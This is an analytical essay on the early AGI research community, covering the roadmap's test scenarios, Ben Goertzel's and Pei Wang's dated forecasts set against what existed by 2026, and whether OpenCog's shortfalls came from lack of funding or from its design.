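| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, or watch a film and describe it |
| School | Join a real high-school class as a character on a screen, and learn as well as the students |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee the way the householder likes it |

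The last one is named after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever manage it. It's a harder version of the search for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot has to explain at the door why it has come, recognise when it has the wrong house, find the equipment and perhaps cope with a coffee pot with a missing lid. Adams and colleagues thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because building a robot that could learn household chores in general would be cheaper than programming one for every kitchen in advance.

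Each scenario was supposed to lead to a set of specific tasks, covering 14 areas of competence such as memory, planning and social interaction. One task for the virtual preschool is a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

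Researchers with rival designs could agree on such tests because they only had to agree on what a mind should be able to do, whereas a single path would have required them to agree on how to build one. Adams and colleagues noted that researchers in deep learning and in developmental robotics (which has robots learn in stages, as infants do) often wanted to start with perception and movement and add language and reasoning later. Those who relied on logic usually wanted the opposite order. If the roadmap had put vision first, a system like NARS would have failed the first milestone for years, however well it reasoned, while putting reasoning first would have made a neural network that could recognise every object in the kitchen look like no progress.

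They therefore ranked the scenarios only roughly, by the level of human development each requires, and set no order for the abilities themselves. They also decided against making the roadmap a competition, because the rules would have had to prioritize some tasks and would have appealed mainly to groups whose methods suited those tasks.

This was sensible diplomacy that made agreement easier to reach, but it also made the agreement less informative. Participants had submitted the scenarios before the workshop. The preschool, for instance, was an idea Goertzel had already developed with a colleague. The final list consists of the scenarios that at least one participant found particularly interesting, so nobody had to accept that a rival's test was more important than their own.

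The scenarios also allowed teams to avoid problems they couldn't solve yet. In the school scenario, the system receives the classroom as ready-made symbols, and hidden human staff can recognise speech and gestures for it if necessary. This lets a team study reasoning without waiting for computer vision. But a system could then do well at school without being able to see, so Laird and Wray's warning about extending partial architectures applies.

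Progress is also hard to measure. Adams and colleagues suggested that a system that did well in half of the areas of competence, in several scenarios, would justify a claim of "very substantial progress", and that 90% would mean its builders were close to their goal. This treats the areas as roughly equal in difficulty. If the missing 10% included learning or the formation of new concepts, the builders might still have a very long way to go. Adams and colleagues admitted that they had no precise measure, and their map has no dates, so nobody could use it to judge whether the field was ahead of schedule or behind.

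Still, a shared set of tests would have been an improvement. According to the article, nearly every project that had given an AI a physical or virtual body had done so in its own incompatible way, which made results hard to repeat or compare. But shared tests could help only if researchers used them. Hammer's later tests of ONA on video games, for instance, used ready-made symbols, which the video-game scenario rules out. DeepMind trained neural networks to play games from the screen image, but it was outside this community and did not need the roadmap.

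### Shelter or self-selection?

This community can be seen as a shelter for a question that the rest of AI had neglected. A good deal of evidence supports this view, including the researchers who hid their interest in AGI, the customers who wouldn't pay for it, and Wang's statement to Digital Futures that few universities in the world offered a course on it. A yearly conference and a journal gave people somewhere to publish work that didn't fit mainstream categories, and gave designs as different as NARS and OpenCog a common audience.

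The neglect wasn't complete, however. Laird and Langley were established researchers who organised meetings on the same subject, and *AI Magazine* published the roadmap. In the 2013 proposal, Goertzel wrote that AGI was becoming an accepted research direction again and cited sessions on it at the main AI conferences. He had a reason to say so because he was asking for money, but the funder could check whether the sessions had taken place.

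The other reading is that the conferences gathered people who were already optimistic. The field's founding definition included a short-term goal, so someone who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to join. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within 20 years. If 40 of those 50 come to a conference, along with 10 of the other 950, then 80% of the people in the room expect AGI within 20 years, compared with 5% of the whole field, even if nobody has changed their mind or exaggerated.

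Funding probably added to the optimism. Someone asking for $80 million has to offer a result soon enough for the donor to care, and a cautious estimate of 50 years would have been a poor pitch at a Singularity Summit. Goertzel's forecasts were probably sincere, since he gave up more secure careers for them and kept working on AGI when there was hardly any money in it. But the people who received money and attention for AGI were likely to be those who thought it was close.

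These two readings are compatible, since any place that welcomes an unpopular idea will attract the people who believe in it most. Self-selection doesn't show that the optimists were wrong, because they may have thought about the question more than their colleagues had, but it matters more for the forecasts than for the designs. Each design had informed critics at the conferences, since Wang and Goertzel disagreed about probability theory and others disagreed about whether to start with perception or logic. Far fewer people there questioned the belief that general intelligence was a realistic near-term project. Researchers who later surveyed the participants about dates were asking a group that had formed largely around that belief.

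## What dates did the builders give, and what existed when those dates came?

Goertzel gave nearly all the dates. Wang said when he expected to finish a reasoning system, but not when it would match a person. Franklin named no year, even in an interview about the risks of advanced AI.

The table lists the forecasts that came with a year, a number of years or, in one case, a century. Where the forecaster gave only an interval, the year in brackets is the date of the statement plus that interval.

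| Forecast | Condition | Project or field | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2006: a "positive Singularity" in ten years (2016) | People really try | Field | Did not happen by 2016 |
| Wang, 2006: last stage of NARS complete in "a few years" | None given | Project, but not for human-level AI | Programs that act on goals exist; completion date unclear |
| Goertzel, 2007: powerful AGI through computer science by 2020 | A concerted effort to fund the area | Field | Did not happen by 2020 |
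| Goertzel, 2007: AGI from Novamente in five years (2012) | Enough funding, and everything goes right | Project | Did not happen; condition not met |
| Goertzel, 2007: AGI through brain emulation around 2040 | No other route gets there first | Field | Not yet due |
| OpenCog roadmap: human-level AGI in 2019–21, self-improvement in 2021–23 | Enough staff and funding, and a design that is roughly right | Project | Neither happened |
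| Wang, 2012: AGI likely this century | Depends on what "AGI" means | Field | Not yet due |
| Goertzel, 2014: a roadmap to human-level AGI complete in "a decade or less" (2024) | None in the paper's summary | Project | Did not happen |
| Goertzel, 2024: superintelligent AGI in three to eight years, probably by 2030 | None reported | Mostly field | Not yet due |

### Franklin and Wang

Franklin discussed the future of AGI with Alexander Kruel, who emailed researchers questions about the risks of AI and published their answers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews to 2011–2013 and gives Kruel's latest list of questions. In the first, Kruel asks for the years by which there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He sent Franklin a different list without that question, so the lack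 of a date in Franklin's answers doesn't mean that Franklin refused to give one.

Franklin told Kruel that he suspected researchers weren't close enough to AGI to be overly concerned yet, though that day might well come. He also saw essentially no chance that a machine at or below human level could make itself vastly superhuman within hours or days, because it would need a long period of development. He asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were half-baked and might change radically if he thought about them more. His answers suggest that he didn't expect AGI soon, but it would be unfair to derive a numerical forecast from them.

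*From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang's paper for the 2006 workshop, divides the development of NARS into four stages. In the first, the system reasons with simple statements such as "mugs are crockery". The second adds compound terms such as sets, and the third allows statements about other statements, so the system can represent "Peter knows that mugs are crockery" or "if the cupboard is empty, the mug is in the sink". The fourth covers events, actions and goals. Wang wrote that after more than two decades of work the first three stages were mostly finished, and that the last "should be completed in a few years".

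The kitchen robot needed the fourth stage to fetch a mug, but completing that stage wouldn't have made it nearly as capable as a person. Wang compared a finished NARS to a baby with great potential and little instinct, which would need extensive education before it was of practical use. He gave no dates for the optional extensions he described, which included sensors, natural language, contact with other NARS systems and special hardware. His "few years" was therefore a forecast for completing the software, not for reaching human-level AI.

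It's hard to say when Wang's group completed the fourth stage, because it never had a clear end. His publication list, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, includes two papers on reasoning about time and causes, from 2015 and 2024, and a 2016 description of OpenNARS. By 2022 at the latest, Hammer's version of NARS was playing Pong, which involves events, actions and goals. Wang's group was still developing the logic after that, and in 2025 he published a second edition of his book on it. The stage probably took longer than "a few years".

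*NARS in the Future*, the last chapter of Wang's 2006 book *Rigid Flexibility*, describes his next steps. Once the logic was mostly complete, he would test it heavily, for example by translating sample texts into Narsese by hand and by comparing the system's inferences with people's. He had deliberately postponed detailed work on the control mechanism, which selects what the system works on, because each new set of inference rules would have forced him to change it. In 2025 he wrote that the group was concentrating on control and on channels for input and output. He had kept to his order of work, though reaching this stage took 19 years. He had set no deadline for control and expected it always to have room for refinement, so he didn't miss one.

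The same chapter suggests why Wang had little use for a human-level deadline. He rejected several criticisms of NARS as invalid because he hadn't designed it to meet the standards they applied, including that it couldn't pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), hadn't solved any practical problem and often made mistakes. This is consistent with his definition of intelligence, but it leaves outsiders with no event to watch for. His publication list includes projects with Cisco and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that used NARS together with other techniques. These show that NARS can be useful, but by his standards practical success doesn't show that it has reached some level.

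*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) comes closer to a date for the whole field. In it, Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, listed several claims, including that AGI was likely this century. He said Wang had privately agreed with them, depending on what "AGI" meant. Wang used the term for a computer system that follows roughly the same principles as the human mind, though its abilities may be quite unlike a typical person's, while Muehlhauser used it for a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest.

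Wang wrote that the kind of AGI described in one of Muehlhauser's papers "will never be built". Muehlhauser asked whether he really meant that, and whether he thought people were close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. Wang's later replies were mostly about safety and didn't answer. His agreement about "this century" therefore isn't a forecast of human-level AI by 2100, since it could come true through a machine that follows the right principles but is worse than people at most jobs.

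### Goertzel's first dates

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a singularity that turns out well for people. He mentioned the talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and, according to The New Atlantis, said he now had just seven years left, which also implies 2016. He added that the original ten years had assumed people really tried.

The countdown is odd if Goertzel meant the condition seriously, because "ten years if we really try" should count from when the trying starts. If nobody was really trying by 2009, there should still have been ten years to go. He might have thought that the effort had begun in 2006, but he ended the 2009 talk by asking for money and programmers, so he can't have thought it was adequate. Taken literally, the countdown keeps the original date but no longer makes it depend on the effort. He may only have been joking about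 his old title, though, and a blogger's brief summary isn't enough to tell.

Goertzel was more careful in remarks published in early 2007. He said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and pointed out that even Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take. He then compared two routes to AGI. One was to learn how the brain works and imitate it, which he expected to take until around 2040 because nobody understood the brain's higher functions. The other was to design a system using computer science, with inspiration from cognitive science. He considered this riskier because the designs might fail, but thought it could be much faster because researchers would not have to wait for neuroscience.

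For the second route he proposed 2020, partly because it "has a nice ring to it". He had reasons for the number but said he had no time to go into them. He claimed that powerful AGI "could quite possibly" exist by then if there was a concerted effort to fund the area, which he said wasn't happening yet.

This forecast got a reasonably fair test. By 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI had large budgets and the stated goal of building AGI, so the funding condition arguably held for the field, at least in the last years before the deadline. Most of that money went into neural networks rather than designs like Goertzel's, but he had contrasted computer science with detailed imitation of the brain, and modern neural networks belong with computer science. No system in 2020 could learn and act across the range of tasks people handle, so the date was wrong. How much this counts against Goertzel depends on how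 much confidence he meant by "quite possibly".

He was more optimistic about his own project, Novamente, and said AGI "could happen in five years from now" with it if the team got enough funding and everything went right. He also said the team had implemented perhaps 40% of the design since 2001, mostly in its spare time. At that pace, between six and seven percentage points a year, the other 60% would have taken about nine more years, until 2016. Finishing in five would have meant going almost twice as fast and left no time to teach the system.

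Teaching had barely begun. Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world based on a video game engine, where a human teacher could control a second figure and type messages to Novamente. Novamente's figure walked a bit awkwardly. The team was working on playing fetch and on hiding an object to see whether the system remembered that it still existed, which babies learn to do. The team hadn't done much on language learning yet. Three people now worked on the project full-time, which should have sped it up. But the 40% figure probably overstated the project's progress, because it measured code and not whether the algorithms helped one another.

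The two 2007 dates also imply that Goertzel thought Novamente was unlikely to get the money. If his own team built AGI in 2012, somebody would have built it by 2012, so his date for the field should have been no later than his date for Novamente. It was eight years later, which makes sense only if the Novamente date was a best case. Quoting it as "Goertzel predicted AGI by 2012" would therefore be unfair. The funding condition was not met, and in 2012 only part of the design existed as code.

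### The OpenCog roadmap, stage by stage

OpenCog's roadmap for 2011 to 2023 began with a virtual agent that had a toddler's abilities and set full human-level AGI for 2019–21, followed by two years of self-improvement. The team made these dates conditional on enough staff, enough funding and a design that was roughly right.

The condition about the design is stranger than it looks. A funding condition concerns something outside the project, and anyone can check later whether the money came. Whether the design is right is most of what a sceptic wants to know. If the builders assume it, their dates are estimates of how long the engineering will take, and say nothing about whether the finished system will think. Suppose the schedule has an 80% chance of holding if all three conditions are met and none otherwise. If there is a 40% chance of enough staff and money, and separately a 30% chance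 that the design is roughly right, the overall chance of AGI on schedule is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or just under 10%. (The numbers are invented, but someone could have believed all of them in 2011 and agreed with every date in the roadmap.)

**2011–12: a toddler-level virtual agent.** OpenCog started this stage with its virtual dogs. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) reported that Goertzel, who led OpenCog, was using it to control game characters in virtual worlds. A year later he wrote that his team had tested its way of handling goals only in fairly simple virtual-world cases. His most detailed account of an agent playing with blocks was a thought experiment, which suggests he had no agent that could do it. The team therefore very probably missed the first stage, although "toddler-level" is vague enough to leave some room for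 argument, since the dogs already learned by imitation and reward, as toddlers do.

OpenCog's goal for **2013–14** was an integrated proto-AGI, an early version of the whole system with its parts working together. In the last year of that stage, Goertzel and Yu (2014) wrote in *From here to AGI* that complex cognitive architectures aimed at AGI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". They were writing about the field in general, but they surely would have mentioned it if OpenCog had been an exception. The grants from this period supported separate applications to game characters, small robots and a phone program that could talk about films. Using some of the same code in all three wouldn't make an integrated mind. A convincing demonstration would have been one system that learned something in a game and then used it to control a robot or answer a question about a film. The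 team doesn't seem to have shown anything like that.

**Advanced learning (2015–16).** This stage is the hardest to score because the phrase doesn't specify how much learning is enough. OpenCog had working learning methods, chiefly MOSES, which evolves small programs. But the team had already applied MOSES to genetic and financial data by 2012, so those uses can't count as progress in 2015 or 2016. The roadmap also needed a different kind of learning. In data analysis, a person picks the problem, prepares the data and decides what counts as a good answer, whereas a virtual child has to work out for itself, for example, that its last five attempts at stacking blocks failed for the same reason.

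**An artificial scientist and a service robot (2017–18).** OpenCog came closest to the artificial scientist in its biomedical work. Goertzel had been considering the idea for years, and his talk at the 2009 summit had "Artificial Bioscientists" in its title. Programs such as MOSES can find combinations of genes associated with a disease, which is useful. But a scientist also has to choose a question, think of explanations, design an experiment to distinguish between them, and notice when the result makes no sense. People did most of this in OpenCog's biomedical analysis. The software was a tool for scientists, and the work was much like the data analysis that Novamente had done for the US National Institutes of Health more than ten years before.

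OpenCog's developers worked on dialogue for Sophia, the best-known robot connected with the project. Sophia is poor evidence that the team had reached this stage, because a service robot has to do chores, such as finding a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Sophia was known for its face and conversation.

Even Sophia's conversations don't tell us much about OpenCog. A robot can give a good answer because somebody wrote the line in advance, because an ordinary chatbot matched some keywords, or because a reasoning system worked the answer out, and the audience can't tell which. A lifelike face also makes it easy to overestimate the software. To count Sophia as evidence for cognitive synergy, we would need records of which program produced each reply, and a set of questions that nobody had prepared for. Without these, Sophia shows at most that the developers could connect some of their software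 to a robot that appeared in public.

OpenCog's developers forecast full human-level AGI for 2019–21. In those years they decided to start again almost from scratch with Hyperon. At the AGI-19 conference, OpenCog developers presented work on finding patterns in symbolic data, which was only one component of a design that should by then have been nearly complete.

OpenCog scheduled self-improvement, its final stage, for 2021–23. By the end of that period, Hyperon had MeTTa, its language for programs that can rewrite themselves. A human-level system might use such a language to improve its own reasoning, but no such system existed, and OpenCog still lacked the agent that the first stage called for.

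OpenCog had pieces relevant to several of the six stages but hadn't clearly completed any of them, so there is no rate of progress from which to estimate how many years late it was. Goertzel had predicted something like this when he argued that little can be learned from the parts of a mind until nearly all of them run together. If he was right, the team could have been close to AGI in 2018 with very little to show for it, but it would also have had little to show if the design didn't work.

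Dividing the forecast into stages made it possible to notice the problem early. A reader who checked at the end of 2012 would have found that the toddler-level system did not exist, and could have moved all the later dates back or questioned whether they still meant anything. With a single forecast of "AGI by 2021", readers would have had no such warning for ten years.

### The dates of 2014 and 2024

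Goertzel and Yu more or less moved the dates back. In their 2014 paper, they proposed that researchers use a single architecture to develop early applications in video games, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and program learning at the same time. They thought this variety was critical because it would keep the system general. A team that spends two years on games alone will be tempted to add shortcuts that work only in games. Most of these shortcuts aren't worth adding when the same software also has to control a robot and prove theorems.

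This is a sensible answer to the difficulty, but it's expensive because each of the six applications needs its own specialists. An architecture that suits all six may also be worse at each than a system built for that application alone. Goertzel was already doing something close to this in Hong Kong.

Goertzel and Yu acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating time for such a project, but projected that the roadmap "could potentially be completed in a decade or less", meaning by the summer of 2024. The result would be AGI systems that carry out a variety of practical tasks that only people could do in 2014. They were forecasting the result of following their roadmap with an AGI architecture. In early 2024 Hyperon was still under construction, and its programming language was still "forthcoming", according to The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). The forecast looks much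 better if it is read loosely to include anyone's software, since language models were doing quite a few such tasks by 2024.

The same article reports Goertzel's next forecast, from a presentation shortly before March 2024. He said he expected a superintelligent AGI, and with it a singularity, within three to eight years, probably by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. His reasons were the recent rapid progress of narrow AI, in which he included large language models; Ray Kurzweil's view that technology in general advances exponentially; and his own work on Hyperon.

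The NESS found the first two unconvincing because exponential growth in one technology at one time doesn't make it a general rule. It noted that passenger aircraft are no faster than they were 50 years ago, and that 20 years ago a general rule of exponential progress would have been no reason to expect a hydrogen economy. It considered Hyperon the best of the three reasons, because it is at least a specific development, but objected that linking many narrow systems might produce only a lot of narrow systems running in parallel. This slightly understates the design, since Goertzel wants the algorithms to share a memory and help one another when they get stuck, not just pass outputs along. But the objection still holds, because nobody had yet shown that they would do so on hard problems.

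There is also some tension between Goertzel's statement that language models are not themselves on a path to AGI and his use of their progress as part of his case that AGI is near. Both claims can be true, since progress in language models might bring money, faster chips and useful components to a system such as Hyperon. But then the forecast depends on how much of that progress carries over to a different kind of design, which we can't judge just from how fast language models improve. Goertzel allowed that he might be wrong and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits (the basic units of such a machine). The article calls this a damning admission, which seems harsh, because a forecaster should be able to say what might prove him wrong. Still, such a large possibility fits badly with a range of only three to eight years.

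### How the interval moved

Here are Goertzel's dates for AGI or a singularity, excluding brain emulation, in the order he gave them. The roadmap's interval starts in the roadmap's first year.

| Year | Milestone | Expected date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Positive singularity | 2016 | 10 |
| 2007 | AGI by anyone, through computer science | 2020 | 13 |
| 2007 | AGI from Novamente, best case | 2012 | 5 |
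| 2009 | Positive singularity | 2016 | 7 |
| 2011 | Human-level AGI from OpenCog | 2019–21 | 8–10 |
| 2014 | Completion of the new roadmap | By 2024 | Up to 10 |
| 2024 | Superintelligent AGI and a singularity | 2027–32, probably by 2030 | 3–8 |

The numbers in the last column look roughly like a constant ten-year forecast for AGI, but the rows don't all measure the same thing. The Novamente date was a best case, the roadmap was a plan, and a singularity is a bigger event than the completion of a human-level system.

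Between 2007 and 2014, the expected date for Goertzel's own system moved from 2012 to as late as 2024, a delay of up to twelve years. This is partly because the 2007 date was a best case and the 2014 date was a plan. The 2011 roadmap and the 2014 paper make a better comparison, since both were plans for building the same kind of system. The roadmap put human-level AGI eight to ten years away, and three years later the paper put it up to ten years away, so by the outer estimates the team had got no closer.

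The date in a conditional forecast can reasonably keep moving later. If Ada says that Loom will take ten years from the day somebody funds it, and nobody does, she should still say ten years in 2014, 2019 and 2024, so her expected date moves one year later every year. The date in an unconditional forecast should stay the same on average, moving later after bad news and earlier after good news. If it keeps moving later, the forecaster has probably been too optimistic and hasn't fully corrected for it.

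Goertzel's record falls between the two. He had some money, though much less than he wanted, and his team built some of the design. His singularity forecasts from 2006 and 2024 show the drift over the longest period. The expected date slipped from 2016 to about 2030, which is 14 years in 18, or about nine months per year. If the whole timeline had been on hold for lack of funding, the date would have slipped by the full 18 years. Judging by his stated reasons, much of the four-year difference probably came from progress in language models.

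The wording also affects how harshly we should judge the old forecasts. Five dates have passed: 2012 for Novamente, 2016 for the singularity, 2020 for the field, 2019–21 for the OpenCog roadmap and 2024 for its successor. Suppose Goertzel privately gave each a 30% chance, which is one way to understand "could quite possibly" and "could potentially". If the five were independent, they would all fail about 17% of the time ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), which would be unlucky but not embarrassing. At 60% each, they would all fail only about 1% of the time. But they weren't independent, because three needed versions of the same design to work and all five needed AGI to be easier than it turned out to be. One mistaken belief could have made all five wrong, so we should count them as closer to one or two failed forecasts than five, especially as Novamente never got the funding its date depended on.

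The 2024 forecast will be easier to judge because, at least as The NESS reports it, it has no funding condition and doesn't require Goertzel's own team to be the one that succeeds. It should also be easier to agree on whether someone has built a superintelligent machine than on whether someone has built a virtual toddler. The forecast range runs from 2027, which is next year, to 2032.

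## Did the projects fall short for lack of money or because of their designs?

Goertzel is the only one of the three builders who has missed his forecast dates for human-level AI, and he attributes this mainly to a lack of funding. Soon after OpenCog's launch in 2008, he wrote that, as far as he could recall, all the forecasts for his own work had assumed adequate funding. In his view, Webmind had adequate funding for a brief period, and Novamente and OpenCog never did.

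### The case for money

Lack of money affected both how much of CogPrime was built and which parts. Goertzel reported in 2010 that his team had built about 40% of the design, choosing the parts largely by what Novamente's paying projects needed.

Goertzel's 2013 proposal to Epstein's foundation listed unfinished work on OpenCog. PLN, the reasoning system, was supposed to choose its next step by checking which past inferences had worked, but the team hadn't implemented that. MOSES, which evolves programs, was supposed to use PLN to learn from its own earlier runs, but that was also future work. The pattern miner was a prototype that couldn't handle large amounts of data. An OpenCog agent couldn't carry out two procedures at once and settle conflicts between them.

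The best argument in Goertzel's favour is that nobody had run a serious test of cognitive synergy by the end of 2013, so critics who say the design had failed by then have no such test to cite.

Goertzel also divided his time among several organizations. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists five years as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the chairmanship of the OpenCog Foundation, and work as chief scientist for SingularityNET spin-offs, including Rejuve, NuNet and SingularityDAO. Other groups had far more money. *Project PrimeAGi*, an undated pitch for his work, mentions Google's $500 million purchase of DeepMind and the $1 billion committed to OpenAI. OpenAI announced that sum in December 2015, so Goertzel was still looking for backers around then or later. He turned to selling tokens in 2017, which suggests that the pitch didn't raise as much as he wanted.

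He asked for little by comparison. In 2010 he estimated that an AGI "toddler", a system with a small child's general abilities, would cost $25 million in the US, or $10–13 million in a cheaper country. A donor who gave the design only a 5% chance of working might reasonably have thought this worth paying, since a clear negative result would also have been useful.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

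Goertzel usually said in advance that his forecasts depended on funding. This was true of both his 2007 dates for computer-science routes to AGI and of the OpenCog roadmap. The clearest exception is Goertzel and Yu's 2014 forecast of "a decade or less". Its summary mentions no such condition, so lack of money is a weaker excuse for that forecast.

But "enough funding" is hard to check without an amount, and Goertzel's amounts varied a great deal. In a rough draft from 2011, *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, Goertzel and Yu proposed to build a system with the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old by 2015. The table compares their draft with the 2010 estimate and with the first phase of the 2013 proposal, which had a similar goal.

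| Plan | Staff and time | Person-years | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 estimate, US | 33 people for 5 years | 165 | $25 million |
| 2011 draft, Hong Kong | About 15 people for 4 years | 60 | $3 million |
| 2013 proposal, first phase | Up to 80 people for 5 years | Up to 400 | $45 million |

Lower costs in Hong Kong explain part of the difference in price, but the amount of labour also varied by a factor of nearly seven. The 2013 system was also supposed to prove theorems and analyse genetic data, which would have taken extra people, but the 2011 toddler was supposed to show every ability on the roadmap workshop's list, at least in a simple form. Someone who knew how much work remained would probably not have given such different figures within three years. The price may have depended partly on what each prospective funder could afford.

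Even the cheapest plan, which called for $3 million, never received that amount. The Hong Kong grants and the sponsor's share came to roughly $1.3 million, and that money paid for separate applications. So no version of the funding condition was met for CogPrime alone.

Webmind was one of the better-funded efforts. By Goertzel's count, it had 45 people doing AGI research at one point, more than the 33 he later thought sufficient. It closed after only about three years, during a market crash, with its AI engine incomplete. But when Goertzel and colleagues quote him on why Webmind didn't lead to AGI, he gives a technical reason. Webmind's design relied on a large number of independent agents running across a network, which the computers of the time couldn't support, so he organised Novamente differently.

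After 2017, SingularityNET gave Goertzel money that he controlled himself. By about 2020, OpenCog's developers had decided to start again because they found the old system slow, hard to scale and hard to use. So in both of the better-funded periods, the builders themselves attributed the project's problems at least partly to technical causes.

OpenCog was open source, so volunteers might have made up for some of the missing money. In the Hyperon paper, Goertzel admits that the project "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers. AGI was unpopular, the software was never easy to use, and newcomers had no simple demonstrations to build on. A larger budget could have paid for better tools and demonstrations, but the difficulty of using the software was not only a budget problem.

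Neural-network researchers also started with much less money than they have now. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that did most to set off the boom in 2012, came from a university group and trained on two consumer graphics cards. It wasn't cheap if you count the decades of earlier academic research and the huge collection of labelled photographs it depended on. But investors could see a working program before they paid for further work.

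The funding explanation could fail if someone paid for a focused attempt at the stated price and it fell short, though even that result would be open to argument. In OpenCog's early days, Goertzel estimated that human-level AGI would take three to ten years with adequate funding. He added that he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile if this estimate were wrong by a factor of five, but would seriously consider another approach if it were wrong by a factor of ten. By that standard, a ten-year plan could run for 50 fully funded years without counting much against the design.

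### The case against the designs

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built what people knew about the subject into their systems, which helped for a while. Then general methods that searched or learned with ever more computing power overtook those systems. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in the ability to discover things and leave out what people have already discovered.

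This criticism applies only partly to CogPrime. MOSES searches, PLN revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and Goertzel never planned to type in everything a mind needs to know. He says in the Hyperon paper that by the early 1980s he found that idea "absurd". But his team did build in a theory of how the mind divides up, with one kind of memory and method for facts, another for skills and so on, and of how these should help each other.

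People have to build those connections by hand. Ten components make 45 possible pairs, and even if only a third of them matter, that leaves 15 connections to design, test and repair whenever a component changes. In a piece on the website of IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, Goertzel calls such close integration "difficult on multiple levels", because designers have to shape each algorithm with the whole system's behaviour in mind. In 2013 OpenCog had several engines for applying rules, each for a different kind of data, and the team had designed a unified one but hadn't built it.

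Getting knowledge into the system was another bottleneck. The 2013 proposal called for loading gene databases and a library of formal mathematics into the Atomspace. It allotted five years to building the system and three more to teaching it and watching it learn. Developers can train a neural network on more text by adding computers, but adding computers does little to speed up a human teacher.

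The hardware made this worse. Graphics processors are fast because they do the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers at once. They are badly suited to following links through a hypergraph, because the program has to jump around in memory and decide at each step where to go next. Goertzel's 2013 budget allowed about $300,000 a year for computers during most of the first phase, and about $8.3 million a year for staff. If Sutton is right, most of the $80 million would have been spent on the wrong thing.

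Perhaps the most serious gap is that OpenCog's developers don't seem to have published a curve showing capability rising with computing power. Developers of neural networks can plot a model's errors against the computation used to train it, and the errors fall fairly predictably over a very wide range. This gives them a rough idea of what ten times the money will buy, which Goertzel couldn't offer a donor. NARS and LIDA have no such curve either, and their best results come from tasks with a few ready-made symbols. But all three projects were small, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they shared a fault or just lacked money.

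Goertzel argues that the most efficient design depends on the hardware. In the mid-1990s he experimented with the Connection Machine, an early computer with many processors working in parallel. He thinks a design like Webmind's would run best on hardware with many thousands of processors that can each run a different program. He is now working with two companies, Simuli and TrueAGI, on a chip that puts processors inside the memory. OpenCog's slowness may therefore be partly due to the chips the industry chose to make. This is a fair explanation for the missing curve, but producing one would still require a working chip that runs Hyperon well.

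Their other reply is that scaling up a single method has limits too. The Hyperon paper describes language models as weak at complex multi-step reasoning and fundamental creativity, and proposes combining them with Hyperon. That judgement was about the models of 2023, and later models are much better at long chains of reasoning. The criticism also leaves Sutton's main question open, because a weakness in language models is not evidence that OpenCog's algorithms would improve with scale.

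In the early 1990s, Goertzel wrote programs in which patterns were supposed to organise themselves into something intelligent. They led to nothing practical, and he wondered whether they were too small or the approach was fundamentally flawed. He still can't answer the same question about OpenCog, partly because of his own theory of what an unfinished mind can do.

### Why partial results say so little

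Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, give a simplified example of a mind that reaches human level only with all ten of its components. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything.

They also make the stronger assumption that a simple narrow program will beat an unfinished AGI system on any particular task. A component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, and they say this matched their experience with OpenCog. They call this idea "tricky cognitive synergy". If it is correct, every test of partial progress favours narrow AI, and builders needn't worry much about unimpressive interim results.

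This protects the design from bad news, but at a price. Suppose a donor gives the design a 30% chance of being right. She expects a half-finished system to do badly with a probability of 95% if the design is right and 98% if it's wrong. The system does badly. Her new probability is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.70} \approx 0.29.$$

Years of weak results have changed the forecaster's estimate by one percentage point, but nothing has given her a reason to go above 30% either. She also has no trend from which to work out a date. If a program's error rate halved every two years, she could extrapolate. Here, performance stays almost flat until the last components are in place, so she can only get a date by guessing how long the remaining code will take to write and assuming that the finished system will work.

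The argument also fits badly with the team's own plans. The OpenCog roadmap had a stage roughly every two years from 2011. The 2013 proposal had yearly milestones, including a test of a three-year-old's abilities in year three, two years before the first phase was due to end. The team also expected each module to show meaningful intelligence on its own, though in a narrower range. If partial systems can show abilities worth measuring, their failures are also evidence.

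Goertzel and Wigmore compare two-thirds of an AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which might not be much use. But a simpler brain can work even if a human brain with a third missing would not. Mice get by with far less brain than we have, and the human brain evolved through a long series of earlier brains that each kept an animal alive. This doesn't prove that OpenCog could have developed in the same way, but it makes it less plausible that minds in general are useful only when complete.

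Some readers of the essay proposed measures of progress in the comments. One wanted a test made up of many tasks, and Goertzel answered that the ranking of systems would depend on how much weight each task got. Richard Loosemore, who agreed with much of the essay, wanted to see a system's learning history. A robot that could make coffee would count only if it had learned simpler skills first. Goertzel replied that programmers could build in the final skill and have the robot reveal it gradually.

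He's right that someone could cheat this way, which would matter in a competition. It matters much less to a team testing whether its own design works, because the team would only be misleading itself.

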